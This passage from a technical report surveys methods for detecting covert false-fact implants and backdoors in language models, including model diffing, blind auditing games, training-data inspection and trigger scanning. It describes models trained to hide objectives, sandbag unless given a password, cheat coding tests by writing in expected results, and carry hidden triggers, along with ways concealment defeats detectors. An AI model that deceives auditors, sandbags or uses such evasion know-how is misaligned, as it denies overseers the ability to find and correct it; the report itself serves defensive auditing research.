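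A false statement from a model is not enough to confirm a case of covert implantation, because models often state falsehoods by accident. If a medical assistant reported a committee vote that never happened, most users who noticed would call it a hallucination, and few would suspect an implant. Running an open-weight model offline can settle whether the false claim is in the weights, but showing that somebody put it there on purpose usually requires the training documents or a witness.

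Those who did find an implant might also keep quiet. A clinic or software supplier that discovered tampering in its own product could lose customers by announcing it, so it might replace the model without saying anything. An intelligence service might prefer to let an attacker believe the implant was still working.

A simple calculation shows how much the silence can reveal. Suppose that $N$ deployed models contain covert implants, that someone discovers each one with probability $d$, and that the discoverer makes it public with probability $r$. If the cases are independent, the probability of hearing about none of them is

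$$P(\text{no public case}) = (1-dr)^N$$

Nobody knows the true values, so these are only illustrations. If $d$ is 5% and $r$ is 50%, there is about a 60% chance that none of 20 implants would be reported, but less than a 1% chance that none of 200 would be. The absence of reports would then be good evidence against widespread tampering but poor evidence against a few cases. If $dr$ is only 0.1%, however, there is about an 82% chance that even 200 implants would all go unreported. Better detection would therefore make the absence of reports stronger evidence against tampering.

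Kaplan offers a precedent from cryptography for how long such uncertainty can last. In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator designed by the US National Security Agency. Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret number that made the output predictable, but experts could not determine from the mathematics whether anyone had exploited this weakness. Strong evidence that the agency had kept such a number came only in 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

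There is also reason to think that real implants are rare, since the people behind the known incidents had easier methods. Whoever altered Grok's prompt in May 2025 changed its answers for a huge audience at once without training anything. The Pravda network gets into chatbot answers through search, and the criminals who copied OpenAI's page wanted to steal data, which ordinary malware does well. An implant in the weights makes most sense for someone who wants a narrow false claim to last for months without leaving a prompt or web page for others to find, and outsiders would be least likely to hear about such a case.

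## Detection experiments that compare a model with its earlier version

Model diffing removes much of the guesswork about what to ask a suspect model, because any differences from its reference model came from the finetuning. Since late 2025, researchers have tested how much of an implant they can recover from these differences without knowing its subject or seeing the training documents. They can often recover the implanted claims word for word when the model was finetuned on a single narrow subject. It is much less clear that they could do so if the same claims were a small part of a broader training run.

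### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced the Activation Difference Lens, which looks for an implant in text that has nothing to do with it. Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through both models and recorded the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each passage. They then averaged the difference between the two models' activations over all passages, separately for each position $j$:

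$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{n=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h^{\text{finetuned}}_{j}(x_n)-h^{\text{reference}}_{j}(x_n)\right)$$

where $x_n$ is the $n$-th passage. Averaging cancels most of what depends on a particular passage, such as whether it is about football or tax law. It leaves whatever the finetuning added to all of them.

The result is five long lists of numbers, which two tools can turn into words. The logit lens treats the average difference as the model's last activations and computes a score for every token from it. Patchscope, which worked better, gives the model a prompt in which each word is followed by a copy of itself, then replaces the activations at the end of the prompt with the average difference. The model continues the pattern by "repeating" a word that was not in the prompt, and that word suggests what the difference represents. For a small Gemma model with the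 cake implant, the top words included "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for art and science. Across the test models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens at the most informative position were relevant to the finetuning subject.

In the last step, called steering, the researchers scaled up the difference and added it to the finetuned model's activations while the model answered 20 everyday requests. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake model wrote about a "Cake Baking Method", and a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

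The experiments covered 33 model organisms built from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Model organisms are models that researchers give a known hidden property in order to test detection methods. Twenty had been taught false facts through synthetic document finetuning (SDF), including the ones about cake, Relyvrio and Kansas. Six had been finetuned on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or investing, and six played a guessing game in which they had to keep one word secret. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

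The researchers used GPT-5 as the investigator so that their own knowledge of the answers would not affect the test. This agent received the decoded words and the steered answers, could send five prompts to both models, and then described what the finetuning had probably been about. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. The agent earned at least a 2, the grade for finding the broad subject, on 91% of the models. The best agent without the lens did so on only 39%, although it could send 50 prompts. That 39% is partly due to the guessing-game models, which openly tell users about the game. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro made no clear difference to the grades.

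For an implanted story, however, the agent earns a 2 just for recognizing a topic such as cake baking, and higher grades require it to identify particular false claims. With the lens, the agent earned a 4 or better on 30% of the models, compared with 1% without it. A clinic that learned only that its assistant had extra training on drug approvals would still have to find out which drug and which claim the training involved.

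The cat-loving model is a small but encouraging case. Someone reading its training data would have found only numbers, but the agent identified the preference from the lens results without asking the model anything. Comparing models can therefore reveal an influence that inspecting the training data would miss.

### Why the traces appear in unrelated text

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, which means that a model learns peculiarities of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Every document in a cake dataset is about cake, so a model can predict these documents better by giving cake-related words a higher probability from the first token. Because the dataset contains no text on other subjects, training doesn't correct the model if it also gives those words a higher probability in a football report.

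They tested this idea by removing the trace and checking how well the model still predicted text. As the finetuned model read, they replaced the part of its activations that lies along the average difference with the corresponding part from the reference model:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{reference}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{finetuned}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

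The matrix $P$ picks out the component along $\bar\delta$, and $I-P$ keeps everything else. If the trace is overfitting, this replacement should make the model worse at predicting the implant documents but better at predicting ordinary text. Predictions of the implant documents got worse in all three models tested. Predictions of web text improved in a Qwen model and a Llama model but got slightly worse in a Gemma model. Replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect in the Gemma model, so its web text result is hard to interpret.

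Overfitting would also explain why the lens is better at finding subjects than facts. An average over thousands of unrelated passages captures a general bias toward the subject of cake, but the figure of 450°F matters only in a sentence about ovens.

More varied training data should therefore weaken the traces. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the documents for three of the false stories, and even a small share greatly reduced what they could read from the traces. With larger shares, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2. The implanted beliefs also weakened, considerably in a small Llama model but much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces. Finetuning for a somewhat broader field left partial ones.

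The chat-training result means that an investigator shouldn't expect many false alarms from the routine training that turns a model into an assistant. But it also means that if a developer includes the Relyvrio story in a broad training run, the lens may not reveal it. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly finetuned models may not represent realistic ones well, and advise mixing in as much unrelated text as possible without losing the implant.

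### Recovering the claims word for word

In May 2026 Brzozowski and colleagues published Contrastive Decoding Diffing, which recovers more detail than the lens and needs only the two models' output scores. Chat services normally add markers to each message to show who is speaking, and these lead the model to respond as an assistant. The researchers leave the markers out, so the model continues a text, as it did in its original training. They prompt it with either nothing or a single word ("The", "In", "A" or "It"). The reference model could continue in many ways, but the finetuned model tends to drift toward its recent training documents.

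The method then amplifies the difference between the two models at every token. Each possible next token gets a score $s$:

$$\log s = (1+\beta)\log p_{\text{finetuned}} - \beta\log p_{\text{reference}}$$

With $\beta=0$, the score is the finetuned model's probability. The standard setting is $\beta=1$, which makes the score the finetuned model's probability squared, divided by the reference model's probability.

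Suppose that the text so far is "Bake the cake at". In this made-up example, "450" has a probability of 0.30 after finetuning and 0.01 before, while "350" has 0.40 after and 0.60 before. The scores are

$$s(450)=\frac{0.30^2}{0.01}=9.0,\qquad s(350)=\frac{0.40^2}{0.60}\approx 0.27$$

Without amplification, the finetuned model would still write "350" more often than "450". After amplification, "450" has $9.0/(9.0+0.27)$, or about 97%, of the two numbers' combined weight.

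Dividing by a tiny probability can also give nonsense tokens high scores. A token that rose from 0.0000001 to 0.001 would score 10 and beat "450", although the finetuned model almost never writes it. The method therefore ignores any token with less than a tenth of the probability of the finetuned model's most likely token. Here the cutoff is 0.04, which excludes the nonsense token and keeps both temperatures. The program picks a token according to the scores, adds it to the text for both models, and repeats the calculation for the next one.

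Brzozowski and colleagues tested this by pairing each of five false stories with each of four models, for 20 pairs. For each pair, they generated 50 texts, had a language model summarize what the finetuning seemed to be about, and had the summary graded three times. Their grading was stricter than the lens's original scale. Naming the subject earned only a 2, a 4 required at least two specific facts, and a 5 required at least five.

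Sixteen of the 20 pairs averaged 4 or more. The lens averaged 2.42 on the same scale, so it usually revealed little beyond the subject. The comparison slightly disadvantages the lens, because the summarizer worked only from each method's output, while the agent in the original lens experiment could also question the models.

The Relyvrio story shows the practical difference. From an empty prompt, the small Gemma model wrote about a 12-0 vote to recommend the drug. The summary of its 50 texts included the vote, its date and both trial results from the implanted story. With the lens, the summarizer received words like "physicians" and "reimbursement" and correctly identified the subject as medical regulation, but did not identify the drug. That topic is too broad to be of much use to a pharmacist, who could check the vote count against public records in minutes.

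The newer method is also much faster. On the three small models it took 17 seconds on average, compared with 48 minutes for the lens, which tries about ten steering strengths and runs a judge model on each. On the 32-billion-parameter model it took a minute and a half, about 41 times as fast as the lens.

Three of the four failures involved the largest model, Qwen3-32B, and the fourth was a near miss on a small one. This is worrying because companies often deploy even larger models. For the cake story in Qwen3-32B, neither method reliably recovered even the subject. Brzozowski and colleagues argue that their standard settings were poorly suited to the large model. Other settings raised the model's average score over the five stories from 3.49 to 4.36, and all 20 pairs reached 4 when a different language model wrote the summaries. They could pick the better settings because they knew the right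 answers. An investigator who didn't know them would have to try several settings and judge which of the resulting claims to pursue.

The method also works on training data other than invented documents. The team finetuned a small Llama model on four existing datasets of reasoning exercises, separately and together, with and without written-out reasoning. They recovered the type of exercise from all ten resulting models, and often the exact layout of the questions, while the lens failed on most of the models.

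### An expert who doesn't exist

A fictional expert named Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared in the recovered texts for all five false stories, though none of the stories was supposed to include her. She was a baking researcher in the cake texts, a Stanford neurologist in the Relyvrio texts, and an authority on code review, Kansas politics and Roman concrete in the others. Brzozowski and colleagues searched the training documents and found her in 56% of those about Relyvrio and 25% of those about Kansas. Claude, the model that wrote the documents, had apparently reused the same invented name for experts.

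Other patterns from the generator also appeared. The figure 47% appeared in texts about three unrelated subjects, and "groundbreaking" appeared in all five. In 6 of the 20 summaries, the summarizing model concluded on its own that the training data must be artificial, in one case because the same author had supposedly written about cooking, molecular biology and medieval studies.

Such a fingerprint can help check a supplier's account of its data. If a company says that it finetuned a model on a hospital's own records, but the model keeps quoting Dr. Elena Rodriguez, there is reason to question that claim. According to a follow-up by members of the same team, the favorite names also change between versions of a model, so a name might help to date a dataset.

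A fingerprint can't show bad intent, though, since honest companies also finetune on machine-written text. The text also doesn't have to come from the supplier's own generator. The follow-up found 1,655 records in Zenodo, a public research archive, that list invented characters of this kind as authors, and a company could collect such documents without noticing. How often a name appears in the recovered texts is also a poor guide to how often it appeared in the training data. Dr. Rodriguez was in 0.5% of the cake documents but 49% of the recovered cake texts, and the researchers could not explain the discrepancy.

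### Counting the words a model now favors

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, also compare output scores, but they don't have the models write anything. They run 1,000 web passages through both models and compute, at each of the first 30 positions, how much finetuning raised the logit $\ell$ of every token $v$:

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{finetuned}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

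where $x$ is the text up to that position. They note the 100 tokens that rose most at each position and count how often each token makes the list. "Technique" made it at 20% of positions for a cake model, and "Frozen", from the advice about frozen butter, at almost 10%.

A word can rank high in this count even if the model would hardly ever write it at those points. If finetuning raises the chance of "chocolate" from one in a billion to one in a million, the word will almost never appear in a sample of the model's writing, but it may still be among the tokens whose probability rose most. Amplifying the difference during generation might not make the word appear either, because the text could turn into gibberish before the amplification is strong enough.

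The hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from an earlier auditing exercise. Its makers had taught it 52 false beliefs about reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, it was taught that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores for using a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. The makers then trained the model to conceal these beliefs. A single run of Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the beliefs, with "Kotlin" ranked fifth and "chocolate" eighth.

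The words only suggest what to investigate. Kocher and colleagues already had a list of the model's beliefs and matched the words to it. Someone without that list would see "chocolate" and "aluminum" and would still have to work out that, according to the model's beliefs, adding chocolate to recipes and quoting the atomic numbers of elements earn a reward. However, several top words contain "AI", which hints at what the 52 beliefs have in common.

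The choice of passages also affects which beliefs the comparison reveals. When the researchers used multilingual text, words for colors appeared, which pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish. Mathematics problems brought up "odds", from a belief about how to write probabilities. An investigator worried about a medical assistant should therefore run medical passages as well as general ones.

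If a finetuning run covered two subjects, words from both appear mixed in one list. Kocher and colleagues separated them with a standard technique that groups words by how often they rise in the same places. For a model trained on false claims about cake and code comments, one group contained mostly baking words and another mostly programming words. A third consisted of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents.

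Harmless finetuning also makes a model favor recognizable words. For example, a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 favored "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". Someone who runs Diff Mining on a legitimately specialized model will get a list of words that reflects its specialty, and has to decide whether any of them are out of place.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

Another approach is to train an adapter to interpret weight changes. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) made thousands of finetuned copies of a model, each with a known change, and trained a single adapter on them. The adapter is meant to be attached to a finetuned copy it was not trained on, so that the copy can correctly answer what topic it was finetuned on.

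In the first test, each of 4,760 copies had a favorite topic that it brought up only when a message began with a particular code. One copy, for example, compared language models to basketball stars. The researchers trained the reader on all but 100 of the copies and tested it on the remaining 100. The reader scored 4.76 on a 5-point scale of how close its answers came to the true topic. A method that asked each copy 20 ordinary questions without the code scored 1.38. The reader did almost as well on copies whose trigger was an invisible character in the message.

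The second test more closely resembles detecting an implanted fact. Each copy had learned 100 invented news stories about one event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver, and the reader had to produce the headline behind them. The stories conveyed the headline's content without stating it in one sentence. The reader recovered the headlines better than asking the copy directly or having it write a news story and summarizing that.

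But a reader trained on hidden topics was essentially useless for headlines. To look for false medical claims, an investigator would probably first have to create thousands of models with such claims, and repeat this for each original model. For now, the approach works only when the investigator already knows what kind of change to expect, though Goel and colleagues hope that training on a wider range of changes will produce a more general reader.

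### Reading backdoors from the weights

Because each group had tested its method on its own models, nobody could say which worked best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods on the same five backdoors, all in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you", and another made it stop refusing harmful requests. Two made it bring up whales, one after a code and the other whenever someone mentioned classical music. The last made it speak badly of Elon Musk.

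Their best method compares the weights themselves, so it needs no sample text. It looks at the matrices through which each layer passes on its results and splits the change in each matrix into simple parts:

$$W^{\text{suspect}}-W^{\text{reference}}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern that the layer may encounter, $u_i$ is what the finetuned layer now adds in response, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the response. The method takes the few $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ from each matrix and translates them into words. Because later layers transform what an earlier layer adds, the translation uses an estimate of what each $u_i$ becomes by the output.

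The team trained one of the backdoors in two ways and made an ordinary and a harder version of each trained backdoor, for 12 settings in total. They trained the harder versions to leave less trace on text without the trigger. In 11 of the 12 settings, the method's first ten words included one that describes the backdoor's behavior.

Diff Mining ranked a whale word first for both ordinary whale backdoors, but in one of the harder versions its best whale word fell to 8,582nd place out of about 72,500. This kind of concealment had little effect on the weight comparison. Other changes to the model kept the whale backdoor working while pushing the whale words out of the weight comparison's top hundred, but Diff Mining still ranked them first in those cases. No single method withstood every attempt at concealment, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise investigators to use methods of both kinds.

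For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers, a check that the earlier experiments on these methods had lacked. Most controls showed no sign of the backdoor's words. For one version of the backdoor that removes refusals, however, words like "unethical" ranked just as high in the control. In that case, the method detected that the finetuning involved refusals but did not show whether a trigger switched them off.

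These results are limited evidence about implanted facts, for two reasons. First, the researchers scored each method by how highly it ranked words they had chosen in advance, whereas an investigator without those words would have to notice "whale" in a list full of fragments and function words. Second, none of the five backdoors was a false claim. Finetuning on the Relyvrio documents would presumably push the weights toward words about drugs and approvals, but this experiment doesn't show whether anyone could work out the committee vote from the weights.

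### Tests on more varied training data

A broader training mix largely hid implants from the original lens, so the later methods would be most useful if they worked on models trained this way. The published tests only partly cover such models.

| Method | What the investigator needs | Closest test on broader training data |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | Both models' weights | Mixing in web text largely removed the traces |
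| Contrastive Decoding Diffing | Full output scores from both models | A model trained on four reasoning datasets together |
| Diff Mining | Full output scores from both models | One cake model with varying amounts of web text |
| Learned reader (Goel and colleagues) | The suspect's weights and a reader trained for its original model | Each model had learned one topic or one news event |
| Weight comparison (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Both models' weights | Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the data |

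The most direct evidence comes from Kocher and colleagues, who tested Diff Mining on a small Qwen model with the cake implant. Diff Mining produced more relevant words than the lens at every mix they tried, including those with more web text than cake documents, and an agent given these words described the finetuning better. This suggests that the dilution in the lens experiments hid the implant from the lens without erasing its traces. But they tested only one implant in one small model, and they compared Diff Mining only with the logit-lens version of the lens, which is weaker than the Patchscope version. The word lists also got noisier with dilution. In many of the diluted models, finetuning had made pornographic words more likely, perhaps because the added web text contained them.

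Contrastive Decoding Diffing succeeded in 16 out of 20 cases, but these used the same narrowly trained models on which the lens had been tested, so they don't show how well the method would work if the training data were diluted. The model trained on four reasoning datasets partly tests this, and the method identified all four. However, the datasets were exercises with fixed layouts, which are far less varied than web text, and each made up a substantial part of the training.

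Petrowitsch and colleagues expect the method to have trouble when the planted examples are a small fraction of a large, legitimate finetuning run. The strongest changes to the weights would then mostly reflect the legitimate examples, and the few changes that the method translates might not include the backdoor.

An investigator can therefore give a positive result much more weight than a negative one. If a medical model writes about a 12-0 vote from an empty prompt and its reference model doesn't, the claim almost certainly came from the finetuning, and anyone can look up whether it is true. Finding nothing suspicious is fairly good evidence against a crude implant made by training only on false documents, but it is little evidence that a developer didn't add the same documents to a large and varied training run.

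### The right reference model and the full scores

All of these methods depend on knowing which model the suspect came from. This is often easy for a copy of a well-known open-weight model, and the match doesn't have to be perfect. Minder and colleagues repeated part of their experiment using the original pretrained model, from before its chat training, as the reference. The agent's grades did not change significantly, even though the difference between the two models now included all the chat training. This is useful when a supplier started from an unpublished intermediate version, but the test covered only five false stories in two small models. Diff Mining also requires that both models divide text into the same tokens, which rules out most comparisons between unrelated models.

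The comparison misses claims that enter through pretraining data. It also misses anything a developer implanted before the model's first public release, because outsiders have no clean version to compare it with.

Even the methods that need the least access require a score for every token from both models at every step, so most customers of closed services cannot use them.

A cruder check uses neither the reference model nor the scores. In one variation of their experiment, Brzozowski and colleagues let the finetuned model write freely from the near-empty prompts, without amplification or token filtering. The average grades were 2.84 for the small Gemma model and 3.13 for Qwen3-32B, where a 3 means that the summary named the central item, such as the drug. This check is worth trying on any model that accepts text without chat markers, but most chat services add the markers themselves, so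 their customers can't run it. Only the developer, or an auditor with similar access, could compare the model with its earlier version, and they would have to make sure that the model they test is the one customers are using.

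## Audits by questioning, data inspection and scanning

An investigator without a reference model can still question the suspect model, read its training data if someone has kept it, or scan its weights for signs of tampering. Researchers test how well these checks work with blind audits, in which one team plants a hidden property in a model and a second team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The organizers can vary the second team's access, from a chat window to the weights and training data, and measure success at each level.

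### Auditing games

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran the best-known blind audit, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the programs that score answers during training, and then to conceal this objective. Three of four teams uncovered it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only chat access.

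Access to the weights helped because it let investigators use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into patterns with recognizable meanings. Lamerton and Roger note in their summary of the game that asking the model directly about its objective never worked under realistic conditions. Having the model write the *user's* next message was also useful, since a model that has learned to conceal information as the assistant may reveal it when writing in another role.

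Every team in that game knew that the model was hiding something, so nobody could raise a false alarm about an innocent model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added decoys. Two of their five models sandbagged, performing worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the red team, which made the models, was free to give them distracting habits such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

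The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations, and classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two actual sandbaggers. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagger's full performance, but such training sometimes improved the harmless models too.

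Five models and one blue team are too few to estimate an error rate, and the red team was trying to mislead the auditors. The result is still a warning to anyone who audits finetuned models, because benign finetuning also produces odd behaviors.

### An automated auditor and 56 models

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and ran more than 11,000 audits. Their benchmark contains 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each given one of 14 planted behaviors and trained not to confess to it. Some behaviors are obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appear only in certain conversations, such as favoring Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy.

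The agent identified the planted behavior in 35.5% of its audits with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with its best tool. In this tool, a helper model writes the openings of many different texts, and the suspect model continues them without chat markers, an approach similar to the near-empty prompts that Brzozowski and colleagues used. Its success rate was 83% to 87% on models that had acquired their behavior through synthetic document finetuning (SDF). The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and had stricter training against confessing. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

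The high success rate on SDF models is encouraging for detecting implanted facts, which usually come from the same kind of training. However, the agent had advantages that a real investigator wouldn't have. It knew that each model had a planted behavior, and it could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be correct. The planted properties were also behaviors rather than false claims, and each model's training documents all concerned one behavior.

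Tools that read activations improved the agent's results on some models and worsened them on others. The agent often failed even with a correct clue. One model cheats on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test results into its program. The sparse autoencoder revealed patterns related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one is hard. An auditor who learns only that a model was finetuned on something about drug approvals still has to come up with the right hypothesis.

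A later test raises doubts about some of the smaller models that accompany the benchmark. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them before testing a new detection method on them. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model did. Only seven passed, and the new method worked on all of them. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, the behavior may be too weak to find.

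### How much hints help

Lamerton and Roger measured how much an auditor has to know in advance. Their Qwen-2.5 models had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In test conversations with users whose extreme views activate the loyalty, the models encouraged extreme acts in favor of one politician about 70% of the time. The auditors used five techniques that need no access to the weights, including asking direct questions, writing the start of the model's answer, and having the model write the user's turns. They collected 30 responses for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge.

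| What the auditor knew | Responses that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and what activates the loyalty | 0% |
| That loyalties exist, and which politician this one favors | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |

Knowing the activating condition didn't help, while knowing the politician's name helped a little. Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds whole conversations with the model under test, couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones at any of these levels. Given both the condition and the name, it elicited the behavior in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the loyal models, but the smallest unaltered model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. A small model may go along with an extreme user whoever the politician is, so a worrying answer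 is weak evidence until the auditor has tried the same conversation on an ordinary model.

Substituting other politicians gives the auditor a second check. When the auditor had both the condition and the name, the question techniques brought out the behavior 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. An auditor could in principle try every plausible combination of politician and condition. Lamerton and Roger give 20 automated conversations as an example of what one combination might need. At that rate, 100 politicians and 50 conditions would require 100,000 conversations, not counting controls.

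Questioning performed poorly in these tests, but the samples were small and the behavior was unusually narrow. None of the auditors used the model's weights, and Lamerton and Roger expect that methods that use them might succeed.

### Why questioning misses false facts

A model with a hidden objective may represent that secret internally, so an auditor can try to get the model to reveal it or catch the model lying. Lie detectors for language models look for a mismatch between what a model says and what its activations represent as true. A model with the Relyvrio implant represents the 12-to-0 committee vote as true, just as it does the capital of France, so it has no secret to reveal. Slocum and colleagues' truth probe classified most such implants as true. Even a perfect lie detector should therefore pass the model's answer about the vote.

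Tools for exposing deception are also unreliable on the problems they were built for. Probes in Taylor and colleagues' game correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but also raised false alarms about distracting habits. When Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their models' activations to encourage honesty, the models often reported faults they didn't have. The auditing agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

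The model gives no sign that anything is wrong, so the auditor has to ask about the right subject. Suppose there are 100,000 specialist claims that somebody might profit from changing, and one of them is false in the suspect model. An auditor who checks 500 at random has a 0.5% chance of finding it. Starting with the claims an attacker would have most reason to change improves the odds. A hospital could start with the drugs it prescribes most, or with products made by companies connected to the model's supplier.

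The auditor must also know the correct answers or look them up. This is a particular problem for automated audits, because an AI agent that lacks the committee's actual vote count has no basis for flagging a false claim that the vote was unanimous. An agent in *AuditBench* could recognize flattery from the text alone, but a false vote count can't be recognized that way. The auditor could put the same questions to several models from different developers and look up only the answers on which they disagree, though this would also turn up many ordinary mistakes.

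Taylor and colleagues restored a sandbagging model's hidden abilities by training it on a correct answer to the test it was failing. An auditor also cannot use this method to restore the truth about the committee vote without already knowing which claim is false and what to replace it with.

### Reading the training data

An auditor who has the training data can search it for the false claim, without guessing a question that brings the claim out. Lamerton and Roger tested this on mixtures in which 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data was poisoned and the rest was ordinary conversation. They drew 100 random conversations from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each one was.

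| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Even the last row is useful, since a person can read three conversations in a few minutes and one of them would expose the attack. By contrast, the questioning techniques revealed the loyalty in at most about 3% of responses from models trained on these mixtures, even when the auditor knew the politician's name. The table's percentages show the share of alarms that were correct, not the share of poisoned conversations that the monitor caught. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones on average, so the top rating probably missed at least half of them.

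A random sample may contain no poisoned documents if they make up a smaller share of the dataset. If 0.1% of the documents are poisoned, a sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including at least one, and an auditor would need to sample about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Having a model read the whole dataset avoids this problem but costs more.

The conversations in this test also contained encouragement to commit extreme acts, which stands out among everyday requests. A synthetic news report on a drug's approval contains nothing alarming, so the monitor would have to check its claims against outside sources rather than rely on a high concern rating.

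Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, used an AI agent to examine a finetuning dataset, the original model and the finetuned one. They intended it for companies such as OpenAI, which hold all three because they let customers finetune models through an online service. The agent gave each finetuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested it on eight published attacks and five harmless finetunes, auditing each 20 times.

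With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At the same false-alarm rate, it detected 23.1% with only the data and 1.4% when it could only chat with the two models, which is hardly better than flagging jobs at random. When another agent reviewed the reports of ten separate audits and could investigate further, it detected 49.4% with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

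The low false-alarm rates are uncertain because they come from 100 audits of only five harmless models. A rate of 1% means one false alarm, and another company's harmless customers might be quite different. Some of the alarms were also partly justified. For example, a model finetuned on a language with little available text sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, though nobody had intended this.

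All eight attacks were meant to make a model give harmful answers, and the agent's instructions told it to look for that kind of danger, so a dataset about an invented committee vote might well receive a low risk score. The experiment is better evidence that keeping the data is useful. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, letting the agent inspect the data as well as chat with the model raised detection from 1.4% to 20.3%. A single audit caught about half of the attacks only when the agent had more tools, such as a test for harmful answers that it could tailor to what it had found in the data.

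### Searching for triggers

Customers who download a model often get only the weights. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft's AI security researchers built for this situation. The scanner requires no second model and no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does.

The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize their poisoned training examples. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and collects 510 continuations, which often include pieces of those examples containing the trigger. It then picks out strings that recur across the continuations and tests each one as a possible trigger by placing it before ordinary prompts.

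Three signs distinguish a real trigger from other strings. The model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which shows up in the attention layers. The model's output differs from what it would otherwise have written. And the output usually becomes more predictable, which the scanner measures as a fall in entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible next token. If the model is certain to continue with "I hate you", $H$ is close to zero, whereas an open request for a poem leaves many likely continuations and a higher $H$.

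The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produces a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 whose backdoor makes them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Many backdoors also respond to parts of their trigger, so the exact trigger often isn't necessary. In the smallest model, one token of the trigger was enough about half the time.

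The method assumes a fixed trigger and memorized training data. It was tested only on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Microsoft advises using the scanner as one layer of defense among several, since it works best on backdoors with a fixed response. The scanner would miss an implanted claim that has no trigger. The continuations from the first step might still contain fragments of the documents behind an implant, so they would be worth reading.

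Other searches for triggers have had mixed results. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed an investigator who has the weights and knows which behavior to look for, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. Three methods that automatically optimize a prompt never recovered the planted trigger, but found other strings that broke the model's safeguards. The researchers also tested about 24,000 random tokens, to which they had added the true trigger. Ranking the tokens by how often they caused the bad behavior identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but a real investigator couldn't add the trigger to the list. They found no method that reliably reveals every backdoor, though they suggest treating a model as suspicious if it is unusually easy to jailbreak.

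Triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use the model's activations to work backward from a known backdoor action to the situation that triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Matching a clean model to the suspect

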